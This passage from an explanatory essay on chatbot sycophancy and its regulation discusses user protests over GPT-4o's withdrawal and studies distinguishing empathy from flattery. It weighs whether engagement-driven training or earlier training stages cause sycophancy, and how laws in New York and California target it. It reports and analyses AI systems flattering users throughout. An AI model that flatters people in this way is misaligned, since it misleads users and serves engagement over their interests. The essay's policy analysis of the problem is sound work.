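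In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) analyzed 150 posts from August 8 and 9 and found emotional attachment to the model in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. The sample is small, mostly from X, and came from searches for reactions to the withdrawal, so it is weak evidence about ChatGPT's users in general. A larger study, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), found attachment in 27% of 1,482 posts. Other people complained that they had lost a tool they had built their work around, or said that paying customers should be able to choose.

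People can miss GPT-4o without wanting flattery. Users called its successors "cold", "robotic" and "soulless", but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of successive GPT models, concluded that the difference was not in empathy. Du and colleagues distinguish empathy, which aims to understand a person, from sycophancy, which only imitates empathy. A chatbot could tell the man that it makes sense he was tired, and also that his friend has now been let down three times. But empathy and sycophancy may be hard to separate in practice, since Rehani and colleagues found that people who saw a chatbot as more sycophantic also tended to see it as more empathetic.

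The protests are therefore good evidence that some adults would resent a general ban, but weaker evidence that they want what New York has banned. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* argues that removing sycophancy entirely may be a mistake, because some people in distress seek out affirming replies. New York's law still allows adults to get such replies, though they may have to prove their age first. The protests also bear on when to regulate. Naito argues that changing a model becomes politically and commercially difficult once people are attached to it, which favors testing before release over later bans.

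If the engagement explanation is right, the canceled subscriptions suggest that a company may lose customers if it makes its chatbot less agreeable and its competitors don't. It might be more willing to make that change if a law required competitors to make it too.

### Is a rough theory good enough?

Legislators can often act without knowing the exact cause of a problem. A ban on outputs, a duty to test and liability without proof of intent would all give companies a reason to reduce flattery, whichever explanation is right. Waiting for certainty could take a long time. In Ye and colleagues' survey, 88.7% of the experts agreed that RLHF or similar preference learning was the main cause of sycophancy, yet Yang and colleagues' results from three small models point to earlier stages of training. Under both explanations, companies choose the training data, the rewards and the version they release,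 and those choices matter for law.

A rough theory does more damage when it determines what investigators look for. If they expect flattery to come from the pursuit of engagement, they will ask for data on return visits and emails about growth. A company that never set an engagement target could look innocent even if its chatbot flattered everyone. California's AB 2023 has this weakness because its definition of sycophancy requires a purpose or effect of optimizing engagement. A company could spend the case disputing that link instead of defending its chatbot's replies.

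A process rule based on the experts' majority view could go wrong too if that view is incomplete. If the rule banned tuning on people's ratings, companies would lose a method that can also reduce sycophancy.

A rough theory is probably good enough for deciding that companies must be responsible for what their chatbots tell people, but not for deciding which measure or training method to forbid. New York loses little by including an engagement clause, because its flattery clause applies even when nobody was pursuing engagement. A state that passed only the engagement clause would be relying on the popular explanation being nearly complete. Investigators can also guard against a wrong theory by asking broad questions. Georgetown Law's list covers engagement and revenue, but also training data, memory and release tests, so the answers could reveal an unexpected cause.
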